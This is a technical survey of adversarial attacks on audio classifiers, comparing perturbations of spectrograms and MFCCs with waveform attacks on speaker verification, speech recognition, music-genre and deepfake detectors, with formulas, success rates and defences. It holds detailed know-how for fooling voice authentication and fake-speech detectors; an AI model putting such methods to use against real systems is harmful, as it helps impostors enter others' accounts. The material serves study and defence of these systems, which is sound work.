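Converting the audio to features and back did little harm to ordinary speech, removed much of the weakest attack and left most of the strongest one. Using mel bands removed more than using the full spectrogram, as expected, since mel bands discard detail. These figures are only a rough guide to feature-space attacks, which change the features directly. The attacks tested here changed the waveform, so part of the perturbation could lie in details that a mel spectrogram doesn't record. The vocoder also used 50 ms frames while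 the verification model used 25 ms ones, and an attacker who knows the preprocessing would use the same frame length for both.

### Keeping the attack among valid spectrograms

The attacker can compensate for the loss with a larger perturbation, or can search only among spectrograms that some sound produces. *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) restricts the search in this way to attack networks that label music by genre. The networks took magnitude spectrograms with 513 values for each 46 ms frame, and adjacent frames overlapped by half. The spectrograms used no mel bands or logarithm, so turning them back into sound only required supplying the phase and keeping the spectrogram consistent.

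The attacks targeted two types of network. The frame-based network passes one frame at a time through three fully connected layers. The convolutional network takes blocks of 100 frames, about 2.35 seconds, and applies filters that span both time and frequency. Both average their class probabilities over the whole excerpt.

For an excerpt with magnitudes X and a chosen genre y, each pass of the attack has three steps:

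1. **Gradient step.** Compute V = X⁽ᵏ⁾ − μ∇L(X⁽ᵏ⁾, y), where μ is the step size, and set any negative magnitudes to zero.
2. **Projection.** Attach the phases of the original recording to V, convert it to a waveform, and compute that waveform's magnitudes, W.
3. **SNR limit.** If W is too far from X, shrink the change: X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (W + νX)/(1 + ν), with ν just large enough to meet the limit.

The attack stops when the network's average probability for y reaches a set threshold, or after a fixed number of passes. The article's formula adds the gradient in step 1, which would raise the loss that the attack is supposed to minimise. The sign must be a mistake, so the version above subtracts the gradient.

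Step 2 is one round of Griffin-Lim with borrowed phases, which Kereliuk and colleagues found to be enough. W comes from an actual waveform, so a classifier that reads that waveform computes exactly W and loses none of the perturbation. Step 3 weakens this guarantee slightly when the limit takes effect, because a blend of two consistent magnitude tables may not be consistent. The SNR in that step compares magnitudes rather than samples, so it ignores phase changes.

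The first experiments used a limit of 15 dB, a probability threshold of 0.9 and a random target genre for each excerpt. One of the attacked systems classified GTZAN, a standard collection of 1,000 excerpts in ten genres. It combined a frame-based network with a random forest, a set of decision trees that chose the genre from the network's hidden layers. The attacker had a form of grey-box access, computing gradients through the network without any knowledge of the forest. Accuracy still fell from 0.49 to chance level, at an average SNR of 23 dB. The convolutional network, tested on the Latin Music Database of 3,229 tracks in ten genres, was more robust, and its accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.41 at about 16 dB.

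The attack could also make the frame-based GTZAN network give almost any label to the same music, failing in only one case over ten tracks and all ten genres. The average SNR was 34.5 dB for a probability of at least 0.5 and 26.8 dB for at least 0.9. Kereliuk and colleagues describe the changes as perceptible but very minor, leaving pitches, rhythm, lyrics and instruments intact. This is their own impression, not the result of a listening test, and it does not cover the much larger changes that the convolutional network required. The clearest differences in both the spectra and the recordings were at high frequencies.

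In a separate experiment on the Latin Music Database, the attacker aimed for an error on every track:

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-based | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
| Frame-based, adversarially trained | 0.55 | 0.06 | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.56 | 0.21 | 9.7 dB |

Kereliuk and colleagues set the limit to −300 dB, which effectively removed it, so the SNRs measure how large a change the attack needed. This was about 1.3% of the music's amplitude for the frame-based network and about a third for the convolutional one. The remaining accuracy of 0.21 reflects that the search reached its maximum number of passes. It doesn't show that a fifth of the tracks were safe, because without a limit an attacker could in principle substitute a different song.

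Kereliuk and colleagues do not explain why the convolutional network held up so much better. If all that mattered were how many small changes add up, it should have held up worse, since it bases each decision on 100 times as many numbers. Input size is evidently a poor guide to robustness when the architectures differ this much.

Adversarial training (training on attacked examples) reduced accuracy on ordinary music by seven or eight percentage points and barely changed the SNRs, which are the better measure of robustness when the attack has no limit. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are so densely packed that training on a few doesn't protect against the rest. But their training examples also differed from the test examples. To save time, they took a single gradient step and skipped the projection, so the networks trained largely on tables that no sound produces.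 In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) note that later work on images produced more robust models by training on PGD examples instead of single-step ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this simplified form of adversarial training than against adversarial training in general.

### Learned vocoders

A neural vocoder is a network that learns from recordings to turn features into a waveform. It usually sounds better than Griffin-Lim, and in Wu and colleagues' test it also did less damage to verification of ordinary speech. But it was no better at preserving an attack. After the round trip from mel features, the error rates under attack were within four percentage points of Griffin-Lim's at both the weakest and the strongest setting. Wu and colleagues explain that a vocoder trained on genuine speech pulls altered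 features back towards genuine ones.

Some defences use this tendency. Joshi and colleagues placed a vocoder in front of a speaker-identification model and combined it with random noise. Accuracy under attack averaged 93%, compared with 52% for the undefended model, even though the attacks took the defence into account. Wu and colleagues found the vocoder too weak to protect speaker verification by itself, so they used it to detect attacks by flagging speech whose verification score changed a lot after the vocoder rebuilt it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this caught between 89% and 99.8% of attacked recordings, depending on attack strength.

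An attacker who alters the features first and runs a vocoder afterwards should therefore expect to lose part of the perturbation. Computing the gradient through the vocoder avoids this, because every step then accounts for what the vocoder does. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, attack speech recognisers this way with

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ)

where E is the speech encoder WavLM and V is the vocoder HiFi-GAN, both with fixed weights. On the recogniser Whisper-small, which the attack used for its gradients, the share of wrong words rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. With the attack term removed from the objective it was only 6.6%, so the rebuilding itself caused few of the errors.

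The attacked speech sounded much like the original. Three automatic quality scores each fell by less than 0.2 points. Ten volunteers heard no difference in 86% of the pairs of original and attacked speech, and they got 5.47% of the words wrong when transcribing the attacked speech. Asking people whether they notice a difference is a more lenient test than ABX, though, because an unsure listener can answer no.

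This success does not carry over directly to acoustic features, because E(x) consists of learned vectors. Liao and colleagues did not test whether a perturbation of a log-mel spectrogram would survive equally well. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) also works on learned values, the compressed representation inside an audio codec, which is a network that compresses and reconstructs recordings. A trained generator alters the compressed values, and the codec's decoder turns them into sound. The gradient runs back from the victim through a differentiable version of its preprocessing and then through the decoder.

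## What feature-space attacks achieved on speech and music

Most published success rates for feature-space attacks come from feeding the altered features directly to the network. Fewer researchers have converted the features back into sound and tested the result, and most of those who did tested it on a different model from the one that supplied the gradients. Three studies from 2017 to 2019, on speaker verification, transcription and music genre, did some of both kinds of test, and all three also asked people to listen. They attacked small networks of their time, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. They are now mainly useful for comparing an attack's effect on the features with its effect after conversion to sound.

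### Speaker verification

Kreuk and colleagues attacked a network that uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer, to produce one embedding per recording. The network averages the embeddings of the claimed speaker's enrolment recordings and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the embedding of the test recording. It then scales and shifts the similarity to get a probability that the voices match. The attack computes the gradient for FGSM by backpropagating from this probability through the cosine similarity and the LSTM to the features of the test recording.

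Kreuk and colleagues trained four such models, one for each combination of two speech collections (YOHO and NTIMIT) and two kinds of features (65 mel bands, and MFCCs computed from them). Half of the examples paired a recording with somebody else's enrolment set, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of about 400 pairs for YOHO and 340 for NTIMIT. The attacks used ε between 0.2 and 0.3, but they do not give the scale of the features, so these values cannot be converted into decibels.

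| Data and features | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, attacked | False acceptances, original | False acceptances, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO, mel | 85.50% | 37.50% | 1.46% | 69.76% |
| YOHO, MFCC | 87.50% | 25.75% | 4.88% | 94.63% |
| NTIMIT, mel | 84.26% | 24.40% | 10.98% | 79.19% |
| NTIMIT, MFCC | 82.14% | 10.20% | 1.73% | 82.08% |

After one gradient step, the model using MFCCs on NTIMIT judged only about one pair in ten correctly. On YOHO with MFCCs, the attack made the model accept nearly every impostor. Such false acceptances are the more serious mistake for something like a bank. The attack degraded the MFCC models more than the mel models on both collections. This is weak evidence that MFCCs are more fragile, because the same ε permits different changes in the sound for the two kinds of features. Changing one MFCC coefficient shifts all the bands of its frame.

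Kreuk and colleagues obtained these figures by feeding the altered features directly to the network. To test the attack on audio, they rebuilt waveforms from altered mel spectrograms and gave them to a model that had not been used to create them. In their cross-feature test, they computed gradients on the YOHO mel model and attacked the YOHO MFCC model. In their cross-dataset test, they computed gradients on the NTIMIT mel model and attacked the same YOHO MFCC model, so both the features and the training data differed.

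| Test on rebuilt sound | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, attacked | False acceptances, original | False acceptances, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-feature | 81.00% | 62.25% | 16% | 46% |
| Cross-dataset | 81.55% | 58.93% | 12% | 46% |

Accuracy fell by 19 and 23 percentage points, compared with 48 to 70 points in the tests on features. The cross-dataset attack caused the larger drop even though its two models had less in common, but with test sets this small, the four-point difference could easily be chance.

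Most of the extra errors were false acceptances. Assuming half of the pairs were impostors, the model's rejections of genuine speakers in the cross-feature test rose from about 22% to 29%, while its acceptances of impostors nearly tripled. Accuracy alone therefore understates how useful the rebuilt sound was for getting into another person's account.

The experiment makes these results look better than they should, partly because the model that supplied the gradients had the same architecture as the target. Kreuk and colleagues nevertheless describe their black-box attacker as knowing nothing about that architecture. The attacker lacked only the target's weights and features, and in some cases its data.

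Converting the features to sound and back also made the model less accurate, even without an attack. On untouched YOHO features, the MFCC model was right 87.50% of the time and accepted 4.88% of impostors. On rebuilt but unattacked YOHO speech, it was right 81% of the time and accepted 16% of impostors. The listening test could not reveal this damage, because both sounds in every pair had been through the conversion. The test also used only sounds rebuilt from mel spectrograms, so nobody listened to speech rebuilt from altered MFCCs, although the MFCC attacks caused the largest falls in accuracy.

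### Transcription and the Houdini loss

A speaker-verification attack can use the model's own training loss, because raising that loss directly makes the yes-or-no answer worse. Transcription failure is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The word error rate has no useful gradient, because a small change in the features either leaves the words unchanged or makes the rate jump.

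Engineers train many recognisers on a smooth stand-in called CTC (connectionist temporal classification), which adds up the probabilities of all the ways of spreading a transcript's characters over the frames. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, objected that nothing guarantees that a worse CTC loss means more wrong words. They proposed a loss that includes the word error rate explicitly. For a correct transcript y and another transcript ŷ,

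L_H = P[g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ] · ℓ(ŷ, y)

where g(x, y) is the score that the network gives to transcript y, γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and ℓ is the task loss, here the word error rate of ŷ.

The first factor, which Cisse and colleagues call a stochastic margin, measures how close ŷ is to beating y. Suppose that every word of ŷ is wrong, so that ℓ = 1. If the correct transcript leads by one point, the loss is about 0.16. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5, and if the correct transcript trails by two points, it is about 0.98. The loss therefore approaches the word error rate of ŷ from below as the network becomes surer of ŷ. It also changes smoothly with the scores, so it has a gradient:

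∇ₓL_H = (1/√(2π)) · e^(−d²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · [∇ₓg(x, ŷ) − ∇ₓg(x, y)]

with d = g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ). The bracket raises the score of the wrong transcript and lowers that of the right one. Everything in front of it is a single number, which sets the length of the gradient.

In the original definition, ŷ is whatever the network currently outputs. An attack cannot start from a correct output, because then ŷ = y and both the task loss and its gradient are zero. Cisse and colleagues therefore let the attacker choose another transcript, and in their speech experiments they used "Forty Two" for every recording. With ŷ fixed, the word error rate ℓ(ŷ, y) is a constant for each recording. If the attack keeps only the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does under the maximum norm, this constant has no effect on the direction of the step, a consequence the paper does not discuss. The step still combines a push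 away from the right transcript with a pull towards a decoy, and that combination probably made the attack stronger, rather than any closer link to the task loss.

Their recogniser resembled the DeepSpeech 2 model, with two convolutional layers, seven recurrent layers and a final fully connected one. It took spectrograms with 25 ms frames every 10 ms. On the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech, its word error rate was 12%. They attacked all 2,620 segments of this set at four strengths:

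| ε | Word error rate, CTC attack | Word error rate, Houdini attack | Character error rate, CTC attack | Character error rate, Houdini attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |

Houdini's advantage was greatest for small changes. At ε = 0.05, the CTC attack raised the word error rate by 8 percentage points, while the Houdini attack raised it by more than 34. Cisse and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the spectrograms from reconstructed audio. Because ε limits the change to the network's input, they most likely measured these rates on the altered spectrograms directly.

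The character error rates are hard to reconcile with the word error rates. English has roughly five or six characters per word, counting the space, so a 12% character error rate means about two wrong characters for every three words. Errors at that rate could make 96% of the words wrong only if many of them added or removed spaces, which makes two words wrong at a time.

In the listening test, about 100 people compared 100 attacked recordings with their originals, with at least nine listeners for each recording. They were right 53.73% of the time, and Cisse and colleagues concluded that people could not reliably hear a difference. But if the answers, at least 900 in all, were independent, guessing would give a result that far from 50% only about one time in forty, so some listeners probably heard a difference in some of the recordings. The test also seems to have used ε = 0.05, since Cisse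 and colleagues quote its result beside the character error rate for that setting. The result is not evidence that the perturbations behind the 96.1% figure are inaudible.

In NeurIPS's published peer reviews of *Houdini* (2017), a referee reported hearing frame artifacts and buzzing in the rebuilt audio, suspected a problem with the phase, and suggested trying Griffin-Lim. Listeners should have had little trouble telling buzzing audio from untouched recordings, so the near-chance result in the listening test suggests that both versions had been through the same conversion, as in Kreuk and colleagues' test.

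Targeted attacks mostly failed. Cisse and colleagues tried to make the network output a chosen sentence by altering the input over many steps. When the target sounded very different from the recording, the output was wrong but did not match the target. When the two sounded similar, the output moved closer to the target but still did not match it. For example, given a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the network produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech did produce its chosen sentences, but it altered the waveform rather than the features.

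Cisse and colleagues also played some of the rebuilt recordings to an Android phone running Google Voice, whose weights they did not have. In the two examples they printed, Google's transcripts contained 8 word errors in 51 words for the original recordings and 37 for the attacked ones. The opening of one sentence, "Her bearing was graceful and animated", became "Mary was grateful then admitted". The perturbation still caused errors after it was converted to sound, played through a loudspeaker, picked up by a microphone and transcribed by a different model. However, Cisse and colleagues chose the examples and gave no success rate, so the result shows that such an attack was possible in 2017 but not how often it would work.

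### Attacks through MFCCs

Iter, Huang and Jermann took the same approach to transcription in a 2017 Stanford technical report. According to *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (2017), they extracted MFCCs from a recording, perturbed them and rebuilt speech that a recogniser would transcribe incorrectly.

*HASP* (2018) used the idea defensively, to stop malicious software from transcribing speakers' conversations while keeping them intelligible to people. The method computes a gradient with respect to the MFCCs of each frame, adds the resulting noise up to a threshold meant to protect sound quality, and joins the frames to cover speech of any length. Working on MFCCs kept the computation small and suited the many recognisers that used them. But the consistency problem especially affects perturbations designed frame by frame, so rebuilding the sound will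 average some of the noise away.

### Music genre

Koerich and colleagues trained one genre classifier on spectrograms and another on waveforms, both from the GTZAN collection, then tested whether an attack on the first would fool the second. They cut each 30-second track into 21 overlapping five-second segments and combined the segment predictions to determine the track's genre. The spectrogram network had four convolutional layers and took either a magnitude spectrogram with 257 frequencies or a mel spectrogram with 64 bands, each with 431 frames. The waveform network took 110,250 samples at a time and began with a fixed bank of filters modelled on the ear.

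Koerich and colleagues attacked the spectrogram network with FGSM and BIM. They combined the altered magnitudes with the original phase to produce sound. They tried this only for magnitude spectrograms, because the audio that Griffin-Lim reconstructed from mel spectrograms was very noisy even without an attack.

| Network and input | Accuracy, unattacked | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
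| Spectrogram network, altered magnitudes | 75.84% | 17.35% | 11.58% |
| Spectrogram network, altered mel bands | 81.87% | 19.32% | 12.09% |
| Waveform network, sound rebuilt from magnitudes | 78.29% | 27.91% | 33.35% |

BIM reduced the spectrogram network's accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing among ten genres. The waveform network did much worse than usual but better than chance. Rebuilding the audio can't have caused its errors, since it scored 77.99% on the original recordings and slightly more on rebuilt ones. The paper's abstract puts the fall from 81.87% to 12.09% beside the waveform network's fall to 27.91%, but the two results come from different features and different attacks. The feature-space accuracy that corresponds to 27.91% is about 17%, from FGSM on magnitude spectrograms.

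BIM was stronger than FGSM on the network that supplied the gradients and weaker on the other one. Repeated steps may have fit BIM's perturbation too closely to the first network, but the two perturbations also differed in loudness. In the rebuilt sound, the average SNR was 14.6 dB for FGSM and 20.2 dB for BIM, so FGSM's change had nearly twice the amplitude. That difference alone might account for a gap of five percentage points, so a fair test would match the SNRs first.

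In a listening test by Koerich and colleagues, four people compared original and attacked versions of the same songs through desktop speakers and, on average, heard a difference in every pair. Most described a small background noise that did not change the genre. This result contradicts the claim, from earlier work the researchers cite, that perturbations at 20 dB or more are imperceptible. The sample is very small, but a result this one-sided is unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers called it disappointing. An earlier attack by Kereliuk and colleagues, on a frame-based network, needed much quieter changes on the same collection.

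The mel spectrograms gave much higher SNRs, 42.7 dB for FGSM and 44.2 dB for BIM, but these figures compare the attacked sound with the rebuilt original rather than with the recording. The rebuilt original had an SNR of only 8.7 dB relative to the recording, so the noise from rebuilding masks the perturbation, as Koerich and colleagues acknowledge.

### Environmental sounds

Later work tested more attacks and more kinds of spectrogram, mostly without turning the altered spectrograms back into sound. Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network, to recognise sounds such as sirens, drills and barking dogs. Its inputs were MFCCs, Fourier spectrograms and wavelet spectrograms, whose analysis window varies in length with frequency. They then ran six gradient-based attacks. Nearly every combination scored above 0.9 out of 1 for fooling the network, across all three kinds of features.

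The attacks differed much more in computation than in success. On MFCCs from the smallest collection, sampled at 8 kHz, FGSM scored 0.98 with a single gradient computation per batch. An attack that Carlini and Wagner designed to find very small perturbations scored 0.99 but needed 1,346. The FGSM and BIM perturbations could grow as large as necessary, so a high score for those two attacks mainly shows that the gradient points in a useful direction, not that a small change is enough.

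Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are less robust, but their evidence is weak. The scores for different settings mostly differ by a few hundredths, and one comparison contradicts the conclusion. Models with 13 MFCCs per frame were about 14% less accurate than models with 20 or more, and were also easier to attack.

### Detectors of fake speech

More recent attacks target audio deepfake detectors, which label speech as genuine or synthetic. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) compares six detectors that take spectrograms with six that take the waveform, on five collections. Its main measure is the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher fakeness score than a random genuine recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the detector has the two classes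 backwards.

| Condition | Average AUC, spectrogram detectors | Average AUC, waveform detectors |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Random noise | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| PGD | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DeepFool repeatedly estimates the nearest point at which the decision changes and steps there. Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, it searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. This may be why both attacks left the waveform detectors near 0.5, while PGD reversed them almost completely.

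Random noise alone reduced the spectrogram detectors to guessing, lowering their AUC from 0.86 to 0.48. The gradient-based perturbation lowered it to about 0.36, a much smaller further drop. Neither Kreuk and colleagues nor Koerich and colleagues report a comparison with random noise of equal size, so part of the falls they measured could also be a reaction to noise in general. This is a bigger concern for Koerich and colleagues' waveform network, which received fairly loud perturbations, than for Kreuk and colleagues' tests on features. Accuracy in those tests fell far below 50%, whereas noise alone would tend to produce guessing rather than systematic error.

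Several of Uddin and colleagues' figures for spectrogram detectors are unreliable. On one of the five collections, each detector has the same results, to two decimals, under all four gradient-based attacks. Some figures also contradict each other. Under FGSM, one detector has an equal error rate of 24% and an AUC of 0.52. At that equal error rate, some threshold catches 76% of fakes with a false alarm rate of 24%, so the AUC must be at least 0.58.

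It is also unclear whether these were feature-space attacks. Uddin and colleagues define the perturbation as an addition to the input audio for all twelve detectors, but do not explain where it entered the detectors that take spectrograms. They ran no listening test. They call the distortion very low because the mean squared error was below 0.01, but they measured it at the mildest settings and on one waveform detector. An FGSM step of 0.001 changes every value by exactly 0.001, which should give a mean squared error of one millionth. The reported errors are between 1,700 and 9,800 times larger, so the measurement must use another scale or include distortion from another source. The study supports the claim that current detectors are brittle, but it does not support a precise figure for feature-space attacks on them.

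### The results side by side

| Study and task | Features and attack | Tested on | Before → after | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreuk and colleagues, speaker verification | MFCC, FGSM | Features, same model | Accuracy 82.14% → 10.20% | None |
| Kreuk and colleagues, speaker verification | Mel, FGSM | Rebuilt sound, different model | Accuracy 81% → 62.25% | 54% correct, against rebuilt originals |
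| Cisse and colleagues, transcription | Spectrogram, Houdini, ε = 0.05 | Probably features, same model | Word error rate 12% → 46.5% | 53.73% correct |
| Cisse and colleagues, transcription | Spectrogram, Houdini | Sound played to Google Voice | 8 → 37 errors in 51 words, two chosen examples | No separate test |
| Koerich and colleagues, music genre | Mel, BIM | Features, same model | Accuracy 81.87% → 12.09% | None |
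| Koerich and colleagues, music genre | Magnitudes, FGSM | Rebuilt sound, waveform model | Accuracy 77.99% → 27.91% | Four, who heard a difference |
| Esmaeilpour and colleagues, environmental sounds | Three kinds, six attacks | Features, same model | Fooling score mostly above 0.9 | None |
| Uddin and colleagues, fake speech | Spectrogram detectors, PGD | Unclear, same model | AUC 0.86 → 0.35 | None |

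Attacks were weaker on rebuilt sound than on features, but every test on rebuilt sound also used a different model. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from the conversion and how much from the new model's different weights. Separating the two would require testing the rebuilt sound on the model that supplied the gradients, which neither Kreuk and colleagues nor Koerich and colleagues report doing. The nearest substitute is Wu and colleagues' round-trip experiment, in which the conversion removed much of a weak perturbation but little of a strong one.

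The listening tests have a similar gap. Listeners in the two speech studies performed close to chance, but in at least one study, and probably both, they were comparing two rebuilt sounds. Koerich and colleagues could rebuild the music almost perfectly, with an SNR above 90 dB when there was no attack. Their listeners therefore heard the perturbation without conversion noise to hide it, and noticed it every time.

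Recent gradient-based attacks on speaker recognition are quieter. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026) compares several on three speaker encoders. The SNR was about 34 dB for BIM and 30 dB for PGD, but the PESQ quality score was only about 3.3 for BIM and 2.8 for PGD, out of about 4.5. The scores hardly differed between encoders, presumably because the limit on the perturbation determines its loudness regardless of the encoder.

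Only the Google Voice examples involved a loudspeaker and a microphone. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 studies of attacks on voice authentication and found that adversarial perturbations work well for an attacker with full access to the model but often fail when played through the air. Cloned voices need no access to the model and routinely fool both machines and people, so an impostor will now find it easier to clone a voice than to perturb a spectrogram.

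## Carrying the gradient through to the waveform

An attacker who changes the waveform directly never has to rebuild sound from altered features. Gong and Poellabauer, in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, gave two reasons to prefer this. One is that rebuilding adds distortion of its own:

total change to the sound = reconstruction loss + perturbation

When 13 to 39 MFCCs represent a frame of 160 to 320 samples, the error from reconstructing the waveform can exceed the perturbation. The smallest change in the features is also generally not the smallest change in the sound, so an attacker who minimises the feature change is optimising the wrong quantity.

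Gong and Poellabauer tested the waveform approach on IEMOCAP, a collection of 10,039 utterances by ten speakers. The tasks were to recognise the speaker's gender, to tell sad from angry speech, and to identify which of four speakers was talking. Each input was six seconds of audio at 16 kHz, or 96,000 values, scaled between 0 and 1. The target model, WaveRNN, takes these values directly as input. Its convolutional layers process each 40 ms frame, and an LSTM then processes the frames in order and outputs a single label.

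The gradient of this network was almost useless because the slopes for the first 60,000 samples were close to zero. The chain rule multiplies in one factor for every time step between a sample and the final label, and a long product of factors below one shrinks toward zero. FGSM would still move those samples by the full ε, but this would barely affect the loss. Gong and Poellabauer call the problem inherent to recurrent networks, but their proof doesn't establish that because it leaves out the recurrent weights, which can make the factors larger than one. Kreuk and colleagues' successful attack on an LSTM also suggests that the problem is common but not inevitable.

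Gong and Poellabauer got around it with a substitute, WaveCNN, which has convolutional layers in place of the LSTM and is about as accurate. They took two FGSM steps on WaveCNN and tested the resulting sound on both networks:

| Task | ε | WaveCNN error | WaveRNN error | Error when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% | 50% |
| Emotion | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% | 50% |
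| Speaker | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% | 75% |

The attack did more damage to WaveRNN than to the network that supplied the gradients, the reverse of the usual pattern. Gong and Poellabauer don't explain why. They report no test of either network on random noise of the same size, so WaveRNN may simply be more sensitive to noise.

For comparison, they reproduced the MFCC method of Iter, Huang and Jermann. Converting speech to MFCCs and back, with no attack at all, distorted it as much as a waveform perturbation of ε = 0.101. By ε = 0.08, the waveform attack had already reduced every classifier to guessing. Ten people then listened to five clips of each kind:

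| Clips | Emotion correct | Gender correct | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform attack, ε = 0.02 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| White noise at the same level | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rebuilt from MFCCs, no attack | 84% | 58% | 6% |

Each row has 50 judgements, so 6% is three of them. The gap is too wide to be chance, but five clips from one inversion method are weak evidence about MFCC attacks in general. The argument is also much weaker for magnitude spectrograms, which Koerich and colleagues turned back into music almost perfectly by reusing the original phase.

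WaveRNN has no fixed feature extractor, so this experiment left open how to attack the many classifiers that do.

### The chain rule through the feature extractor

If f(x) is the table of features computed from the samples x, the gradient for the waveform is

∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇_f L, with J_ij = ∂f_i/∂x_j

A feature-space attack uses the gradient ∇_f L. The Jacobian, J, contains the derivative of every feature with respect to every sample. For one second of sound and a 98 × 40 log-mel spectrogram, J has 3,920 rows and 16,000 columns. At least 97.5% of its entries are zero, since each feature depends only on the 400 samples in its frame. Backpropagation passes gradients back through the feature extractor one step at a time, as it does through the layers of the network, so it never constructs J in full.

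Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, give the derivative of each step for log-magnitude features. Mel bands and MFCCs add two weighted sums, whose derivatives are just the weights:

| Step | Derivative |
|---|---|
| Window | w(n) |
| Fourier transform | e^(−2πikn/N) |
| Squared magnitude | 2·Re X(k) and 2·Im X(k) |
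| Mel band | Hₘ(k) |
| Logarithm | 1/E(m) |
| Cosine transform | cos(πi(j − ½)/40) |

Multiplying the steps up to the logarithm gives the slope of one log-mel value with respect to one sample of its frame:

∂L(m)/∂x(n) = (2·w(n)/E(m)) · Σₖ Hₘ(k) · |X(k)| · cos(2πkn/N + φₖ)

where φₖ is the phase of X(k). The features discard the phase, but their slopes depend on it, so the gradient contains the timing information that an altered spectrogram lacks. Suppose that a band contains a single wave of magnitude 100. Adding a wave of magnitude 1 exactly in step with it raises the log energy by about 0.02. Adding the same wave a quarter of a cycle out of step raises it by only 0.0001. The gradient favours the wave that is in step, and the attacker never has to estimate a phase.

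Working on samples also solves the consistency problem, because any change produces a real waveform with a valid spectrogram. The gradient for each sample adds up its effects on all the frames that contain it. If the classifier receives the waveform digitally, it computes exactly the features the attacker planned for, apart from any rounding when the file is saved.

### Whether MFCCs can be differentiated

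Early researchers disagreed about whether this calculation was possible. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, wrote that the spectrogram and MFCC layers "are not differentiable", and they used a search method that needs no gradients. The table above shows that these layers are differentiable, except for the logarithm at zero energy, which the usual floor handles. They were right, though, that training a network doesn't require gradients through the MFCCs. Software that treats MFCCs as fixed inputs doesn't need to compute those gradients, so an attacker has to add the calculation. Carlini and Wagner did so in the same month for the recogniser DeepSpeech.

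Some other processing steps, such as the rounding in MP3 compression, have no useful derivative. Carlini and Wagner handled MP3 by running the real compressor on the forward pass and computing gradients on the backward pass as if it had left the audio unchanged. This approximation, called the straight-through estimator, gives inexact steps that are still useful on average. The resulting examples survived compression but needed perturbations about 15 dB louder.

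*WaveGuard* tried the same approximation, using the gradient at the output as the gradient at the input, against its own defence, which converts speech to a mel spectrogram and back with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. The attack failed. A likely reason is that MP3 roughly preserves each sample, while Griffin-Lim returns a waveform with different phases, so a gradient for its output can point the wrong way for its input. *WaveGuard* instead built a differentiable version of the whole conversion, including Griffin-Lim's repeated steps, and used it for the backward pass.

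### Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence

DeepSpeech computes its features 50 times a second and passes them through LSTM layers. For every frame, it outputs a probability for each letter, for the space and for a "blank". To get text, the decoder merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks, which means that many frame sequences produce the same text. With three frames, for example, five sequences produce "no": n-n-o, n-o-o, blank-n-o, n-blank-o and n-o-blank. The CTC loss for "no" is minus the logarithm of the sum of their probabilities.

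Carlini and Wagner looked for a perturbation that would

minimise Σδᵢ² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

where t is the target sentence and c sets how much success matters relative to quietness. Their loudness measure compares the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the recording:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(max|δᵢ| / max|xᵢ|)

Unlike with SNR, a lower number means a quieter perturbation. Minimising the loudest sample directly tends to make the search oscillate, so the attack lowered the limit, τ, in stages. It started with a generous τ, found a perturbation that worked, then lowered τ and continued from there until the search could no longer find a solution.

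Carlini and Wagner tested 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection with ten incorrect target sentences each, and counted only exact matches as successes. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The mean distortion was −31 dB, or about 2.8% of the recording's peak, but the 95% interval ran from −45 to −15 dB, with the upper end at about 18% of the peak. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB of distortion, while longer recordings were easier to attack. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when ten were generated together.

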